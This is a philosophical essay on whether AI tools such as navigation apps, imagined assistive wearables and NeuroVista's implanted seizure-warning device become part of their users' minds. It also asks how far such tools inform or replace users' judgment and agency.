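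Using the app fluently can also keep the driver from noticing what she doesn't know. Her attention is on the road, and she is unlikely to wonder why she is on the ring road unless something goes wrong. When she arrives, she has good evidence that the app can find the station, but no evidence that the ring road was the better choice, because she did not drive the other route at the same time. She may have followed worse routes for years and remember only successful journeys.

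She can be similarly misled about her own competence. Andrada and colleagues count the changes a technology produces in its users among the things hidden from them, and mention the effects of constant GPS use on people's ability to find their way. These effects can be good or bad, and ordinary users have no access to the relevant data. Telakivi and colleagues expect the driver's navigation skills to deteriorate if she never drives without the app. She would have no reason to notice on a normal working day, since she finds every address, and she might learn of the loss only when her phone ran out of power in an unfamiliar district.

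Andrada and colleagues do not conclude that a driver should always be able to see how a navigation app works. Using the example of Google Maps, they point out that obtrusive alerts about every change of route could be highly dangerous on the road. But a driver planning a journey may need to know why the algorithm prefers one route, or to change how it allocates routes. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman, they associate fluent use with basic agency, the capacity to act, and insight into how the system works with strong agency, which includes reflecting on one's projects and reorganising them over time. A navigation system can serve both at different times. They contrast this with the algorithm that selected posts for Facebook's users, which was so easy to use that it went unnoticed but let people see or change very little.

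The app's opacity raises an objection that did not apply to Otto, who wrote his notebook himself and knew how the entries got there. Suppose the app recommends the ring road because that route usually saves fuel. On the extended view, the driver has judged the ring road better by a standard she has never heard of and might reject if her passenger were late for a train. People can usually say what they were trying to achieve when they made a judgment, even if they can't say how their brains reached it. The driver can say that she was trying to reach the station, but that doesn't explain why she took the ring road, since the other route also went there.

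### Wheeler's case for tools that stay noticeable

Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* distinguishes AI that normally runs without a human user, such as a self-driving car, from AI that is closely coupled with one, such as many phone apps. Nobody would say that a passenger in a self-driving taxi was finding the way herself. The taxi driver's app, however, is of the second kind.

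Michael Wheeler's main argument, published in 2019, begins with a weakness of deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind much modern AI. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that a network that could sort images into cars and non-cars classified some cars as non-cars after they altered the images by amounts too small for people to see. Engineers can add such images to the training data, but Wheeler suspects that the errors may then reappear elsewhere. He worries more broadly that these networks learn to sort the world differently from their users.

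He then imagines a wearable device that classifies the situations its user is in and projects the results into her field of view. With practice she might stop noticing that the information came from a device. She would catch some of its mistakes before they caused harm, but subtle changes, for instance in how she classified other people, might guide her behaviour until it was too late to correct them. If the device also counted as part of her mind, its classifications would be things she unconsciously believed, and other people might judge her for acting on them as they would for any other unconscious belief.

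Wheeler therefore recommends that designers of this kind of technology resist the usual ideal of a tool that disappears in use. He assumes that a tool must be transparent in use to become part of its user's mind, so a tool that stayed noticeable would instead support her thinking from outside, as embedded cognition describes. He does not object to invisible doorknobs, or to extension into simpler devices that don't carry the same risk.

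It is harder to say how noticeable the tools should be. The architect Usman Haque has proposed buildings whose occupants hold something like a conversation with the computers that control the space. Wheeler thinks this goes too far, because people rarely want misunderstandings and arguments with their tools. He looks for a middle course, which he illustrates with music. The Muzak corporation piped specially flattened recordings into workplaces to keep staff working steadily, and meant them to be heard but not listened to. Wheeler wants smart tools to be more like ordinary music, which attracts attention without interrupting what the listener is doing. He suggests road signs and the spoken directions of map applications as models.

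The taxi driver may well hear spoken directions all day, and she notices and follows them. Wheeler is right that such directions are available for critical assessment, but she also needs a reason to assess them and some knowledge to assess them with. If the app tells her to take the second exit, she can object if that exit is closed. However clearly she hears the instruction, though, she can't compare the recommended route with the one through the centre, because the app hasn't told her about it. A screen that showed both routes, with the expected time for each and the reason for the recommendation, would help her more than louder directions.

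Wheeler's premise about extension is also in dispute. In *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, Smart, Andrada and Clowes deny that a resource must be transparent in use to be part of someone's mind. Critics of the requirement point out that people can notice even the machinery inside their heads. In a story by Daniel Dennett, a man looks at his own brain, which sits in a vat and controls his body by radio, and he still thinks with it. Tetris players also watch the pieces they rotate, yet many philosophers treat their button-pressing as a standard example of extended thinking.

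*Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* defends the requirement but interprets it differently. On this account, a person can use a resource transparently while noticing it, as long as her use does not depend on attending to it as an object. Someone practised with a calculator can see its buttons while thinking only of the sum. On either view, making the app noticeable would not be enough to stop it from being part of the driver's mind.

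Telakivi and colleagues consider whether to return to embedded cognition, as Wheeler does, when a device weakens its user's agency. They cite Clowes, Smart and Richard Heersmink's observation that the main open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whichever label one uses. This seems right for the driver, because even if the app is an outside support, she still follows a route selected by a standard she doesn't know.

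### Users who notice when something is wrong

In *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, Naeem and Hauser (2024) argue that Wheeler's remedy is usually unnecessary, because people can use AI transparently and still be responsible about what they believe. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names objects in front of its wearer. Saira, who is blind, has worn one for a year. She no longer notices the voice and would say simply that she is aware of a door in front of her.

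Some faulty tools never reach this stage. An early version of EarSpeak failed to mention closed doors, so another user, Amna, had to pay constant attention to avoid walking into them. She could not use the device transparently, so on Wheeler's own premise its errors could not count as hers. Naeem and Hauser then suppose that Amna has to keep the device and decides to believe it when it names something but to infer nothing when it is silent. After a while she does this without thinking. Her way of using the device is now reliable, even though the device itself is still partly unreliable. They consider this difference important because the whole process matters for her beliefs, not the technology alone.

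A fault that is rare or random is harder to learn. Suppose Saira's EarSpeak begins to miss one table in a hundred. She may still find out, for example when she hears nothing while facing a table she knows is in her kitchen. The device then becomes conspicuous, like a hammer that breaks in the carpenter's hand. Naeem and Hauser say the same happens with the body's own senses. Someone who thinks she sees a lion in the shadows of a city street rejects the belief at once and becomes aware that her eyes can fail in the dark.

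They call a process *epistemically integrated* when it is reliable and its user is in a position to notice if it stops being so. Metaphysical integration only makes a process part of someone's mind, and they think Wheeler's danger arises when people have metaphysical integration without epistemic integration. A user can reach epistemic integration by learning what makes the system reliable, as Saira might if she were a computer engineer who read about its faults and updates. This is often impossible with neural networks, which are opaque even to experts. But she can also reach it through long use, as the beliefs she gets from the system mix with her older ones until a bad output seems out of place to her.

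The second route depends on what she already believes. Naeem and Hauser describe a cardiologist whose surgical AI suggests cutting a vein she was trained to treat with great care, which gives her grounds to reject the suggestion and suspect the machine. A member of the public who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy has much less to go on. If it mentions sunlight, she may remember that the deep sea is dark, but if it says the creatures eat certain rocks, she could easily believe it. Naeem and Hauser conclude that experts should be the ones to use expert systems. They also recommend that devices report how confident their outputs are and make their failures obvious, and they concede that AI prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable in use.

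Their account fits the taxi driver well when the app's mistake is visible on the road. If the app directs her into a pedestrian street, she will see the bollards and stop. But to suspect a bad choice between the ring road and the centre, she would need a rough idea of how long each route takes at five o'clock, which taxi drivers used to learn by getting stuck in traffic. Someone who drove for twenty years before she bought the app still has that knowledge and can be as alert as the cardiologist. The driver in Telakivi and colleagues' example learned the city through the app, and her independent skills are negligible. She is a professional, but in judging routes she is closer to the person asking about deep-sea creatures.

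Naeem and Hauser's defence therefore depends on knowledge that heavy reliance may erode. They partly anticipate this difficulty when they say that training human experts remains as important as before and that AI should not replace human expertise. But a driver has little incentive to keep up a skill she never seems to need, and a passenger cannot know whether she has kept it.

### Accuracy, Truetemp and cognitive character

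The trust-and-glue conditions do not require accuracy. Clark and Chalmers used "reliable" to mean available, whereas philosophers who study knowledge usually call a process reliable if it produces far more true beliefs than false ones. An app that was always on, easy to consult and completely trusted would meet all three of Clark's conditions even if it sent the driver by the slowest road every time.

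Omitting accuracy is reasonable in an account of what belongs to a mind, since a mistaken belief like Twin Otto's is still a belief. But accuracy matters to whether the driver *knows* that the route is the best one, which is a separate question from whether she has thought about it.

Accuracy alone doesn't appear to be enough for knowledge. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, whose description Sankey (2022) quotes in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*. A surgeon implants a small device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature very accurately and causes him to think of the temperature it has measured. Truetemp has no idea that he has the implant, and he finds his thoughts about the temperature rather odd. Lehrer devised the case against process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A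 reliable process produced Truetemp's beliefs, yet many philosophers think that they are not justified and that he doesn't know the temperature.

Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, objects that Lehrer's description leaves out too much and so leads readers to mistaken assumptions about Truetemp. Beebe argues from studies of real people who received new perceptual faculties that Truetemp would have to differ from the man readers imagine. The objection has some force, because if Truetemp had lived with the device for years and learned that his odd thoughts were right whenever he passed a thermometer, it would seem natural to call the device a new sense. The original verdict appears to depend on his having no such history.

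Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, proposed that someone knows something only if her true belief comes from a reliable process that is properly integrated into her cognitive character, meaning her settled abilities and habits for finding things out, so that her success is to a significant degree to her credit. Truetemp does not meet this requirement. His thermometer is reliable, but it has no connection with how he otherwise forms or checks his beliefs, and the surgeon deserves most of the credit for his being right. The process does not have to be inside the body, and Pritchard thinks the requirement is compatible with extended cognition. An outside device that someone has made part of her way of finding things out could therefore meet the requirement better than an implant that she knows nothing about.

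Naeem and Hauser note that Pritchard originally allowed an undemanding kind of integration, in which a person uses a process for long enough and it consistently gives her true beliefs, provided that she would notice if any of them proved wrong. They prefer the more active kind, which he also later endorsed, because long use alone does not make anyone sensitive to a change. In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, Carter and Kallestrup describe a related worry among epistemologists, that extended cognition could credit people with implausibly large amounts of knowledge. If mere access and trust made the app's outputs the driver's knowledge, she would know the best route between any two addresses in the country.

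The driver is better off than Truetemp. She knows that she has the app, she chose to use it, and she would soon notice if it began to direct her to the wrong addresses. It has taken her to the right place thousands of times, and on Pritchard's requirement she probably knows, when she sets off, that this road leads to the station. It is much less clear that she knows it is the *best* road. None of those arrivals tested that belief, and she would have no reason to notice if the app's rankings became worse by a few minutes a journey. The app can therefore be well integrated into how she gets to places but badly integrated into how she chooses between routes.

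Which route is best also depends on what someone wants. An app might correctly identify the quickest route, but that route could still be wrong for a passenger who gets carsick on winding roads. An address is a matter of fact, but a recommendation can be judged right only after someone decides what counts as right. If the driver didn't decide that, an accurate recommendation shows only that the app met a standard set by others.

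### Is the brain any less opaque?

A defender of extension can answer the simplest form of the objection by pointing out that the driver does not know how her brain works either. A colleague of hers who has driven the city for twenty years without an app may feel that the ring road will be slow today without being able to explain why, and he certainly cannot describe the activity of his neurons. If the feeling is still his own judgment, as Ruth's hunches about dough were hers, then by the parity principle opacity alone cannot disqualify the app.

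One remaining difference is that the colleague's hunches, like Ruth's, change with experience. If the ring road is slow several times this month, he will feel differently about it next month. The driver's journeys do not correct her app in this way. A delay may annoy her, but the next route will be the same unless the information reaches the company that runs the app, and the company can also change the rankings for its own reasons.

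People also know a good deal about how their own faculties fail, even though they know very little about how they work. They learn over a lifetime that they see poorly in the dark and forget names more often when they are tired, and they allow for it. They can also help one another. A friend who hears that someone mistook a shadow for a lion can guess what happened, because shadows have deceived him too. Errors in neural networks, however, may follow no pattern that a user could learn. Naeem and Hauser discuss minute alterations to a stop sign that make a vision system read it as a right-of-way sign. A driver who relied on the system would have no reason to be suspicious, since either sign is equally likely at a junction. Naeem and Hauser answer that people can also remove an ordinary stop sign, and that the law protects drivers by forbidding it. This is a fair answer about sabotage, but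 a law against tampering does not protect drivers from a network's own misclassifications.

The contrast with the brain is easy to overstate. Many human errors persist through a lifetime of experience, and people often feel most confident where they have never been corrected. An app can also earn trust the way a sense does, as EarSpeak did for Saira, who could check it against doors and tables. The driver has no similar way to check the app's choice of route, and she would still have none if the same software ran on a chip in her head.

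This kind of feedback varies greatly with the subject of the advice. A driver notices a wrong turning within seconds but may never notice that a route is four minutes too long. The woman who took the fixed-rate mortgage won't know for years whether the other loan would have been cheaper, and by then her adviser may run on different software. Even if her adviser were more accurate than the navigation app, she could still have less reason than the taxi driver to treat its advice as she treats her own memories.

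The driver could get some of this feedback back by switching the app off one day a week, or by sometimes taking the other road and noting the time. She could also use the planning settings that Andrada and colleagues recommend to tell the app to avoid tolls or to prefer main roads for passengers who feel ill. She would then have accepted part of the standard before she heard the result. This is a weak form of past endorsement, because it covers the aims of the choice but not the choice itself. The algorithm would be as opaque as before, but its output would now depend on her reasons, and she would have some idea of when to overrule it. We could fairly call her choice of the ring road an advised judgment, whether or not the app was part of her mind. That description is much harder to defend for a driver who has never opened the settings and no longer knows the other road.

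## Imagined assistants that strengthen or take over a user's agency

The taxi driver's app can meet every condition on Clark's later list and still leave her unable to say why she is on the ring road. Some philosophers who write about AI extenders have therefore turned from the boundaries of the mind to agency, a person's capacity to act on her own reasons and answer for what she does. Their examples are mostly imaginary, though the technology for many of the devices already exists.

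### Extension, partnership and replacement

Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is closely coupled to a person and improves her thinking, and whose whole benefit disappears when she loses it. Losing it may even leave her worse off than before she had it, if her own abilities have weakened in the meantime. The definition excludes drugs that improve thinking, because they work inside the brain, and anything a person has learned, because she keeps it after the teaching ends. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

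A[E] stands for a person A extended by a device E, A + E for A and E as two cooperating agents, and A ← E for a person whom the device has replaced or overridden.

A machine translation program can take over a user's task or extend her abilities, depending on how she uses it. Someone who gives it a whole novel and takes back the finished translation has delegated the job, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold do not call extension, however good the program may be. Someone who works with the program regularly learns where it fails. She leaves the easy sentences to it, handles the ones she expects it to get wrong, and corrects whatever makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, the result can be much better than she or the program could have managed alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count her as extended, or A[E], because the program has no autonomy and she controls how its output fits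 into her task.

An adviser that forms its own recommendations is harder to classify, because autonomy can mean different things. A mortgage adviser that only answers questions is not autonomous in the sense of pursuing its own aims. But Hernández-Orallo and Vold also describe non-autonomous systems as ones that do not perform tasks on their own. An adviser that takes in a woman's documents and returns a finished conclusion has performed the task on its own, much as the program did with the novel, so by that standard it is not an extender. Yet Hernández-Orallo and Vold include planning and decision-making among the abilities that AI could extend, and they allow that a parent, who is plainly autonomous, can extend a child.

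These remarks are consistent if what matters is who controls the particular task. A parent who suggests the next step while the child works out a sum could be extending the child, while a parent who does the homework has replaced her. The woman with the mortgage might ask her adviser what each loan would cost if she sold the house in three years, then compare the answers herself, which would make her A[E]. If she asked which loan to take and signed the form, she would be closer to A ← E, even with the same software. A + E would suit an adviser with a job of its own, such as negotiating with the bank while she looked at houses.

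This standard conflicts with the trust-and-glue conditions. Automatic endorsement counts in favour of extension on Clark's list, but here only the translator who checks and corrects becomes an extended agent. Hernández-Orallo and Vold in effect bring back Butler's demand for control but drop his assumption that the controller's thinking must all take place in the head. They also foresee that users may lose this control. People tend to avoid mental effort and companies want to make money, so designers may add new functions faster than users gain abilities from them.

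### Riku's helmet and Reko's planner

Thought experiments by Telakivi and colleagues make it easier to see what a person loses when she loses control. Telakivi and colleagues use three conditions for being a moral agent, someone whom others can properly hold responsible. For each condition, they imagine one person who meets it only with the help of a device and another who stops meeting it because of a device.

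| Condition | The device helps the person meet it | The device stops the person meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Can make free choices | Mari, whose shirt helps her control her impulses | Reko, whose assistant plans his days |
| Can deliberate about what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons | Riku, whose helmet reads emotions | Jari, whose memory aid sometimes supplies events that never happened |
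| Has the motivation and ability to act on that deliberation | Lisa, whose pump lifts her mood when she is trying to act | Sari, whose "moral enhancer" gives prompts that do not feel like her own |

A person may have one of these capacities strongly or weakly, and may have it at work but not among friends. Telakivi and colleagues therefore say that a device usually alters someone's moral agency only in a particular area of life.

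Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who, like some people on the autism spectrum, cannot recognise other people's emotions. He often fails to notice that he has upset somebody, so he cannot consider what to do about it, although he would very much like to. He habitually wears a helmet that detects signs of emotion in faces, movements and tones of voice, and he learns to use this information when he deliberates. They conclude that he becomes responsible for his behaviour in the kind of social situation where his condition had previously excused him.

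The helmet does more for Riku than the notebook does for Otto. Riku did not form the view that his colleague is upset, so some of the judging about what is true now takes place in the helmet. He still has to judge what to do. He may apologise, wait until the meeting is over, or decide that she has no good reason to be upset. He can also check the helmet by asking her. If she says she is only tired, he has learned something about its mistakes, whereas the taxi driver has no comparable way to learn about the road she did not take.

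Reko can manage without a device but would like some help. He has a busy job, children to take to their hobbies and old friends he wants to keep up with. He installs an app that connects to his wearable devices and prompts him throughout the day. It schedules his tasks in ways he would not have thought of, suggests replies to messages, and sometimes advises him to give up a commitment altogether. He likes the arrangement at first but later begins to feel that the app is making his decisions for him. Telakivi and colleagues agree, saying that his choices now result from the device, which manipulates him, and that this undermines his status as a moral agent.

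The story doesn't establish that Reko has lost the capacity for free choice. Nobody in it is trying to manipulate him, the app promotes the efficiency he wanted, and he can still ignore its prompts. Telakivi and colleagues think he would probably recover his lost capacities if he stopped using the app, although such devices can be addictive and unused skills decay. If he would recover them, he may still have the capacity for free choice but have stopped exercising it, at least in the early months.

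Reko's feeling of having lost control is also an unreliable sign of whether he has lost it. Another user might follow every prompt for years without unease. That user would have even less control than Reko, and by Clark's test the app would be more securely part of his mind.

### Alike as cognitive systems, different as agents

Both men rely on a device for some of their thinking, and both devices might meet the conditions for extended cognition. But Telakivi and colleagues find it easy to say that Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent, and much less natural to say the same of Reko and his app. Reko already seems to be a moral agent, and the app seems to prevent him from acting as one.

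They explain the asymmetry by distinguishing two levels of description. At the cognitive level, a scientist asks what carries out a process such as recognising an emotion or planning a week, and the answer may include a device in both cases. At the agentive level, we ask who acted, for what reasons, and whether that person was in control. Facts about cognition help answer these questions, because nobody can act for reasons without being able to think, but they do not settle them. Two systems can therefore be alike as cognitive systems and differ as agents.

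Telakivi and colleagues then suggest using the conditions of moral agency to decide what belongs to the agent. Whatever provides the capacities that make someone a moral agent is part of that agent. Riku's helmet qualifies, since without it he could not deliberate about other people's feelings. Reko's app takes a capacity away, so it is an outside influence on him.

This would be a circular explanation of why Reko's decisions are not his own. If we placed the app outside him because it suppressed his agency, we could not then say that it suppressed his agency because it was outside him. The three conditions must therefore be what separates the two cases. Telakivi and colleagues adapted them from the philosopher Kenneth Himma's general account of moral agency, so they were not invented just for this purpose.

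They could still merely express approval of what happened to Riku and disapproval of what happened to Reko. We can test this by changing the outcomes. Suppose Riku uses his helmet to find out when colleagues are too distressed to refuse him a favour. He is still deliberating on facts he used to miss, so he is still responsible, and he now deserves blame. Suppose also that Reko's app is excellent, so that the children are never late and his friends hear from him every month. This doesn't make the choices any more his. The distinction seems to depend on how a decision came about, not on whether we like the result.

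The conditions have a different weakness when we apply them to advice. They describe what a person is capable of, but whether an adviser informed or replaced her judgment depends on what happened on a particular occasion. Ruth was a moral agent with all her capacities intact, and she was capable of comparing two ways to deduct the cost of an oven. But she signed her tax return without reading it, so the accountant decided for her. We also need to ask whether she used her capacities in making this decision.

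The makers of Riku's helmet could add functions to it each year. The first version shows that a colleague is upset. The second adds that she became upset when he interrupted her. The third recommends an apology, and the fourth displays the words, which he reads aloud. He could trust all four equally and find them equally easy to use. With the second version, he has to see for himself that an interruption calls for an apology. With the third, he can still reject the recommendation if he remembers that she interrupted him first. With the fourth, he may be apologising without knowing what for.

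Between the second version and the fourth, Riku's own reasons gradually stop making a difference to what he does. This gives a principled way to distinguish advised from replaced judgment, but the boundary is vague. It can also vary between conversations, since Riku might read out one apology without thinking and refuse to read out another. Reko could cross the boundary in the opposite direction with few changes to his software. If the app showed him that a work dinner clashed with his daughter's concert and left the choice to him, his judgment would be advised.

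An advised judgment requires more than deciding for one's own reasons. Jari, in the table, deliberates as carefully as before but relies partly on false memories. An adviser might similarly present only the facts that favour a fixed-rate mortgage. The woman could weigh them conscientiously and decide for herself, yet the adviser would have settled the outcome. To make an advised judgment, she therefore also needs some chance of noticing what is missing, which requires the kind of background knowledge the taxi driver lacked.

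### Whether it matters that a device is part of the mind

Even if these questions about reasons and control can separate Riku from Reko, it may still matter whether either device is literally part of its user's mind. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink say that some ethical concerns remain whichever view one takes, but that the choice of view seems to have important consequences for other concerns. Telakivi and colleagues cite this chapter for something close to the stronger claim that the choice is unimportant.

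Clowes and colleagues' main example, which concerns responsibility, is Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system to evaluate candidates so closely that it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. On the embedded view, Janet used an opaque tool, and attention turns to its developer. On the extended view, the biased decisions came from her own cognitive apparatus, and people are normally responsible for what that produces. The paired example is Anna, an architect who designs buildings with specialised software. They think Anna, not the software's creator, deserves the credit for her designs.

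Anna's case is weak evidence that the choice between the extended and embedded views matters. She deserves credit because she controls how the software contributes to the design, and an embedded theorist can say so too, just as we can praise a violinist's playing without counting the violin as part of her mind. Janet's case is more difficult, but the embedded view doesn't clear her of blame if she had reason to test the system and never did. The extended view doesn't obviously condemn her either, since people disagree about how far anyone is to blame for a bias in her own brain that she had no way to discover. On either view, we would want to know what she could have noticed and whether she was free to overrule the system.

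Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when anxiety overtakes him. His behaviour improves when a smartwatch begins to warn him of an attack and suggest ways of calming down. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he deserves less credit now than on the rare occasions when he used to succeed by sheer effort, and say the answer may depend on whether the watch counts as part of him. But his new successes seem less impressive because they are easier, and they are equally easy whether or not the watch is part of him.

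People with an interest in the label could still use it to assign blame. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that a manufacturer might prefer to describe its product as an extender, because the extended person would then plausibly remain responsible for mistakes. Companies might also get around a ban on autonomous systems by putting an extended human in the post, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call an extended "zombie". A doctor who signed whatever a diagnostic system produced would meet a legal requirement for human supervision without supervising anything. If she were automatically responsible for any output that counted as part of her mind, the arrangement would protect the manufacturer and her employer but not her or her patients.

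The extended and embedded views raise much the same worry about autonomy. Clowes and colleagues imagine someone who goes on a diet while using an AI extender that anticipates her wishes from her past behaviour. It keeps showing her offers and pictures of takeaway food, and one day an unexpected pizza arrives. An extended theorist might compare the app to a craving and an embedded theorist might compare it to a persistent salesman, but on either view the app makes it harder for her to become a different sort of person. Clowes and colleagues contrast this with wearable trackers, which people use to set exercise or sleep goals and monitor their progress. Someone who chooses her own goal and changes her behaviour to reach it may be exercising more agency than before, if she has some idea of how the tracker works.

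Clowes and colleagues identify a more lasting disagreement, about protection. An extended theorist thinks that treating Otto's notebook as mere property does not adequately respect his dignity. An embedded theorist replies that property law already protects the notebook and that the extended view wrongly turns claims about objects into claims about persons. This dispute is about how wrong it is for someone else to interfere with a device, and neither position implies that the device's owner made a particular decision.

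### Moral reasons for choosing a label

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza proposed in 2022 that ethics might settle whether the mind extends into devices. According to *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023), the proposal starts from the problem that experiments do not seem able to favour either the extended or the embedded view, because both can describe the same brain, device and interaction. Farina and Lavazza suggested that moral preferences might then guide the choice, and that people could accept the morally preferable view, without certainty, as a description of the facts.

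One of their arguments came from earlier work by Clowes. If the mind is only in the head, people who hand over tasks to their devices seem to be draining their minds, but if the mind can extend, they are taking the devices into themselves and can become smarter. Caroline King had made a related argument about Dana, a student who needs a graphic organiser, a visual aid for arranging ideas, to plan and make complex decisions. King thought that on the embedded view we would have to regard Dana as incapable of making these decisions, and that this would further marginalise people with learning disabilities. On the extended view, we can say that Dana is able to make them.

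Guido Cassinadri replied to Farina and Lavazza in the same year, criticising four of their arguments. He held that the moral advantages they claimed for extension came from the further moral assumptions they had combined with it. Cassinadri and Fasoli make the same criticism of the arguments about draining minds and about Dana. They say both arguments rest on the assumption that depending on support is worse than managing alone, and avoid that judgement of the dependent person only by counting the support as part of her. If depending on support is an ordinary part of human life, Dana loses no dignity if her support is a tool she uses rather than part of her. Farina and Lavazza (2022) replied in *Why There Are Still Moral Reasons to Prefer Extended over Embedded* that they still consider the extended view more inclusive and more progressive.

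Cassinadri has the stronger argument, because being kinder doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. Farina and Lavazza could say that the dispute is partly about how to use words such as "mind" and "belief", as Clark and Chalmers allowed, and that moral usefulness is a fair reason for choosing one usage over another. But the usage would then have to be useful for Reko as well as for Dana. If people become smarter when a device becomes part of them, then Reko has become a better planner, and the change he complains about counts as an improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers the more cautious possibility that AI could enable people to *behave* as if they were more intelligent without increasing their natural intelligence. This describes Reko more accurately, since his weeks run as if he had planned them well.

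Riku deserves credit for his apology even if the extended view is wrong and the helmet is only a piece of equipment, because he apologises out of care for someone he has learned he hurt. Cassinadri and Fasoli add that arguments like King's overlook the skill involved in using a tool and in managing one's own thinking while using it. Riku would show this skill if he discovered that the helmet mistakes tiredness for anger and began to ask people how they feel before apologising.

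## A seizure-warning implant that a patient came to regard as part of herself

From 2010, surgeons in Melbourne gave fifteen people with epilepsy a device that, like Riku's imaginary helmet, picked up signals its users could not perceive. About 30 per cent of people with epilepsy go on having seizures despite medication. The seizures may take up less than one per cent of their time, but they rarely know when the next will come, so they cannot safely swim or take a bath alone. The device estimated how likely a seizure was but did nothing to stop it, and the user decided what to do.

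### From brain recordings to a coloured light

*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reported the trial. The device's maker, NeuroVista of Seattle, paid for it. The participants were adults who had two to twelve disabling seizures a month. Surgeons laid strips carrying 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest. The unit sent its recordings wirelessly to a box the participant carried. A red light on the box meant a seizure was likely, white meant a moderate likelihood and blue a low one.

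*Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019) describes how the engineers turned recordings into coloured lights. The software could calculate 288 features of the signal, such as its average strength at one electrode or how closely the signals at two electrodes matched. At first the box only recorded. NeuroVista's staff marked when each participant's seizures had happened, and a cluster of computers selected the 16 features that best distinguished the time before that person's seizures from ordinary time. The company then loaded the personal algorithm onto the box and switched on the lights.

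A system that warned all the time would never miss a seizure, so Cook and his colleagues required the red light to be on for more than 65 per cent of seizures and to do better than random warnings. Eleven participants' algorithms passed, with the light on for 65 to 100 per cent of seizures. Three algorithms failed, and one participant had the device removed before it had recorded enough data.

Accuracy varied widely once people were using the warnings. Among the ten participants who reached the four-month assessment, the red light caught 66 per cent of seizures on average, but only 18 per cent for one woman. For another, aged 49, it caught all three seizures while being on for 3 per cent of the time, and the blue light was on for 88 per cent. A red light that came on at random for 3 per cent of the time would have coincided with all three about once in 37,000 tries. The warnings were clearly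 informative, but three seizures are too few to show that they were nearly perfect, because a system that caught only half of her seizures would catch three in a row one time in eight.

Cook and colleagues found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life at four months. An average over so few people could easily hide large changes in opposite directions, and later interviews suggest that it did.

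### Patient 6 and the other participants

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 6 said it had felt like an alien at first, but she grew used to it until "it was me, it became me". She said she slept better, could bake and shower safely, and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

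Patient 6 is almost certainly Rita Leggett, the 49-year-old with the three seizures. Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of Tasmania, managed to reach six people, and she was the last. Christine Kenneally's 2021 *New Yorker* article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* also attributes nearly the same words to her. Her first warning came at the hairdresser, and she had time to go home and get into bed. Later she took an anti-seizure drug when the red light came on. With the device she also tried online dating for the first time, and married a man she met that way.

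NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending 70 million dollars. The implant's battery lasted only about three years, and no one would be there to help if a lead broke or the wound became infected. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023), Leggett tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. The doctors let her keep it as long as they could, and she was the last participant to have it removed. She said she felt she had left part of herself behind.

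Patient 3 had a very different experience. She told Gilbert that the box was always beeping and always red, and that it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She had previously pretended that her epilepsy did not exist, and with the device she became depressed. Kenneally interviewed Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22 and had much the same experience. Galvin felt as if someone else were inside her head, and she was enormously relieved when the device was removed. It had been working correctly, detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. The trial's table lists a woman of her age whose red light was on 29 per cent of the time and whose blue light never came on.

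Patient 4 had no strong feelings about the device, ignored its warnings, carried on as before, and would not call it "an integral part of me".

### Whether the implant met the conditions

Leggett almost fully met the condition of constant use. She kept the box near her day and night, even when she showered. Her one exception in three years was her wedding day, when she left it off because it did not go with her dress and she had a feeling that she would be all right. The device was also easy to consult, since she only had to glance at a light.

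The electrodes lay on Leggett's brain, but they only recorded its activity. The warning appeared on a box outside her body, and she had to look at it. People tend to think of an implant as further inside the mind than a notebook, but by the objection that Chalmers takes most seriously, her warnings were outside her mind, like Otto's notebook and unlike Diva's circuit.

Leggett also endorsed the warnings automatically, or nearly so. She said the device was as dependable as time itself and compared it with an alarm clock. The trial's tests gave her good evidence for this trust, but she had little chance to gather her own. If she took a drug when the red light came on and no seizure followed, either the drug had prevented one or the warning had been false. She could not tell which, just as the taxi driver cannot tell whether the other road would have been quicker. The researchers could check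 the algorithm more easily because they had first run it without showing participants its predictions.

Past endorsement is clearly missing. Leggett had never accepted that a seizure was coming before the light came on, and the first warning shocked her. She had kept a diary of her seizures, which may have helped train the algorithm, and the forecasts were based on her own brain activity. But NeuroVista's engineers decided which features of that activity mattered, and they retrained many participants' algorithms about every four months. Unlike Otto, who wrote his own notebook, Leggett supplied data that other people interpreted.

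A defender of extension could point out that some people with epilepsy get warnings without any device. They have an aura, a strange sensation that comes before a seizure, and they act on it much as Leggett acted on the red light. The aura is part of their mental life although they did not deliberately produce it or endorse it beforehand. By the parity principle, the light might seem to deserve the same status. This is a better argument than the one for Ruth's accountant, because no second person is doing the thinking. But taking readings from the user's body does not make a device part of her mind, since a thermometer does that too. A person also feels an aura, whereas Leggett had to see a light and know what its colours meant.

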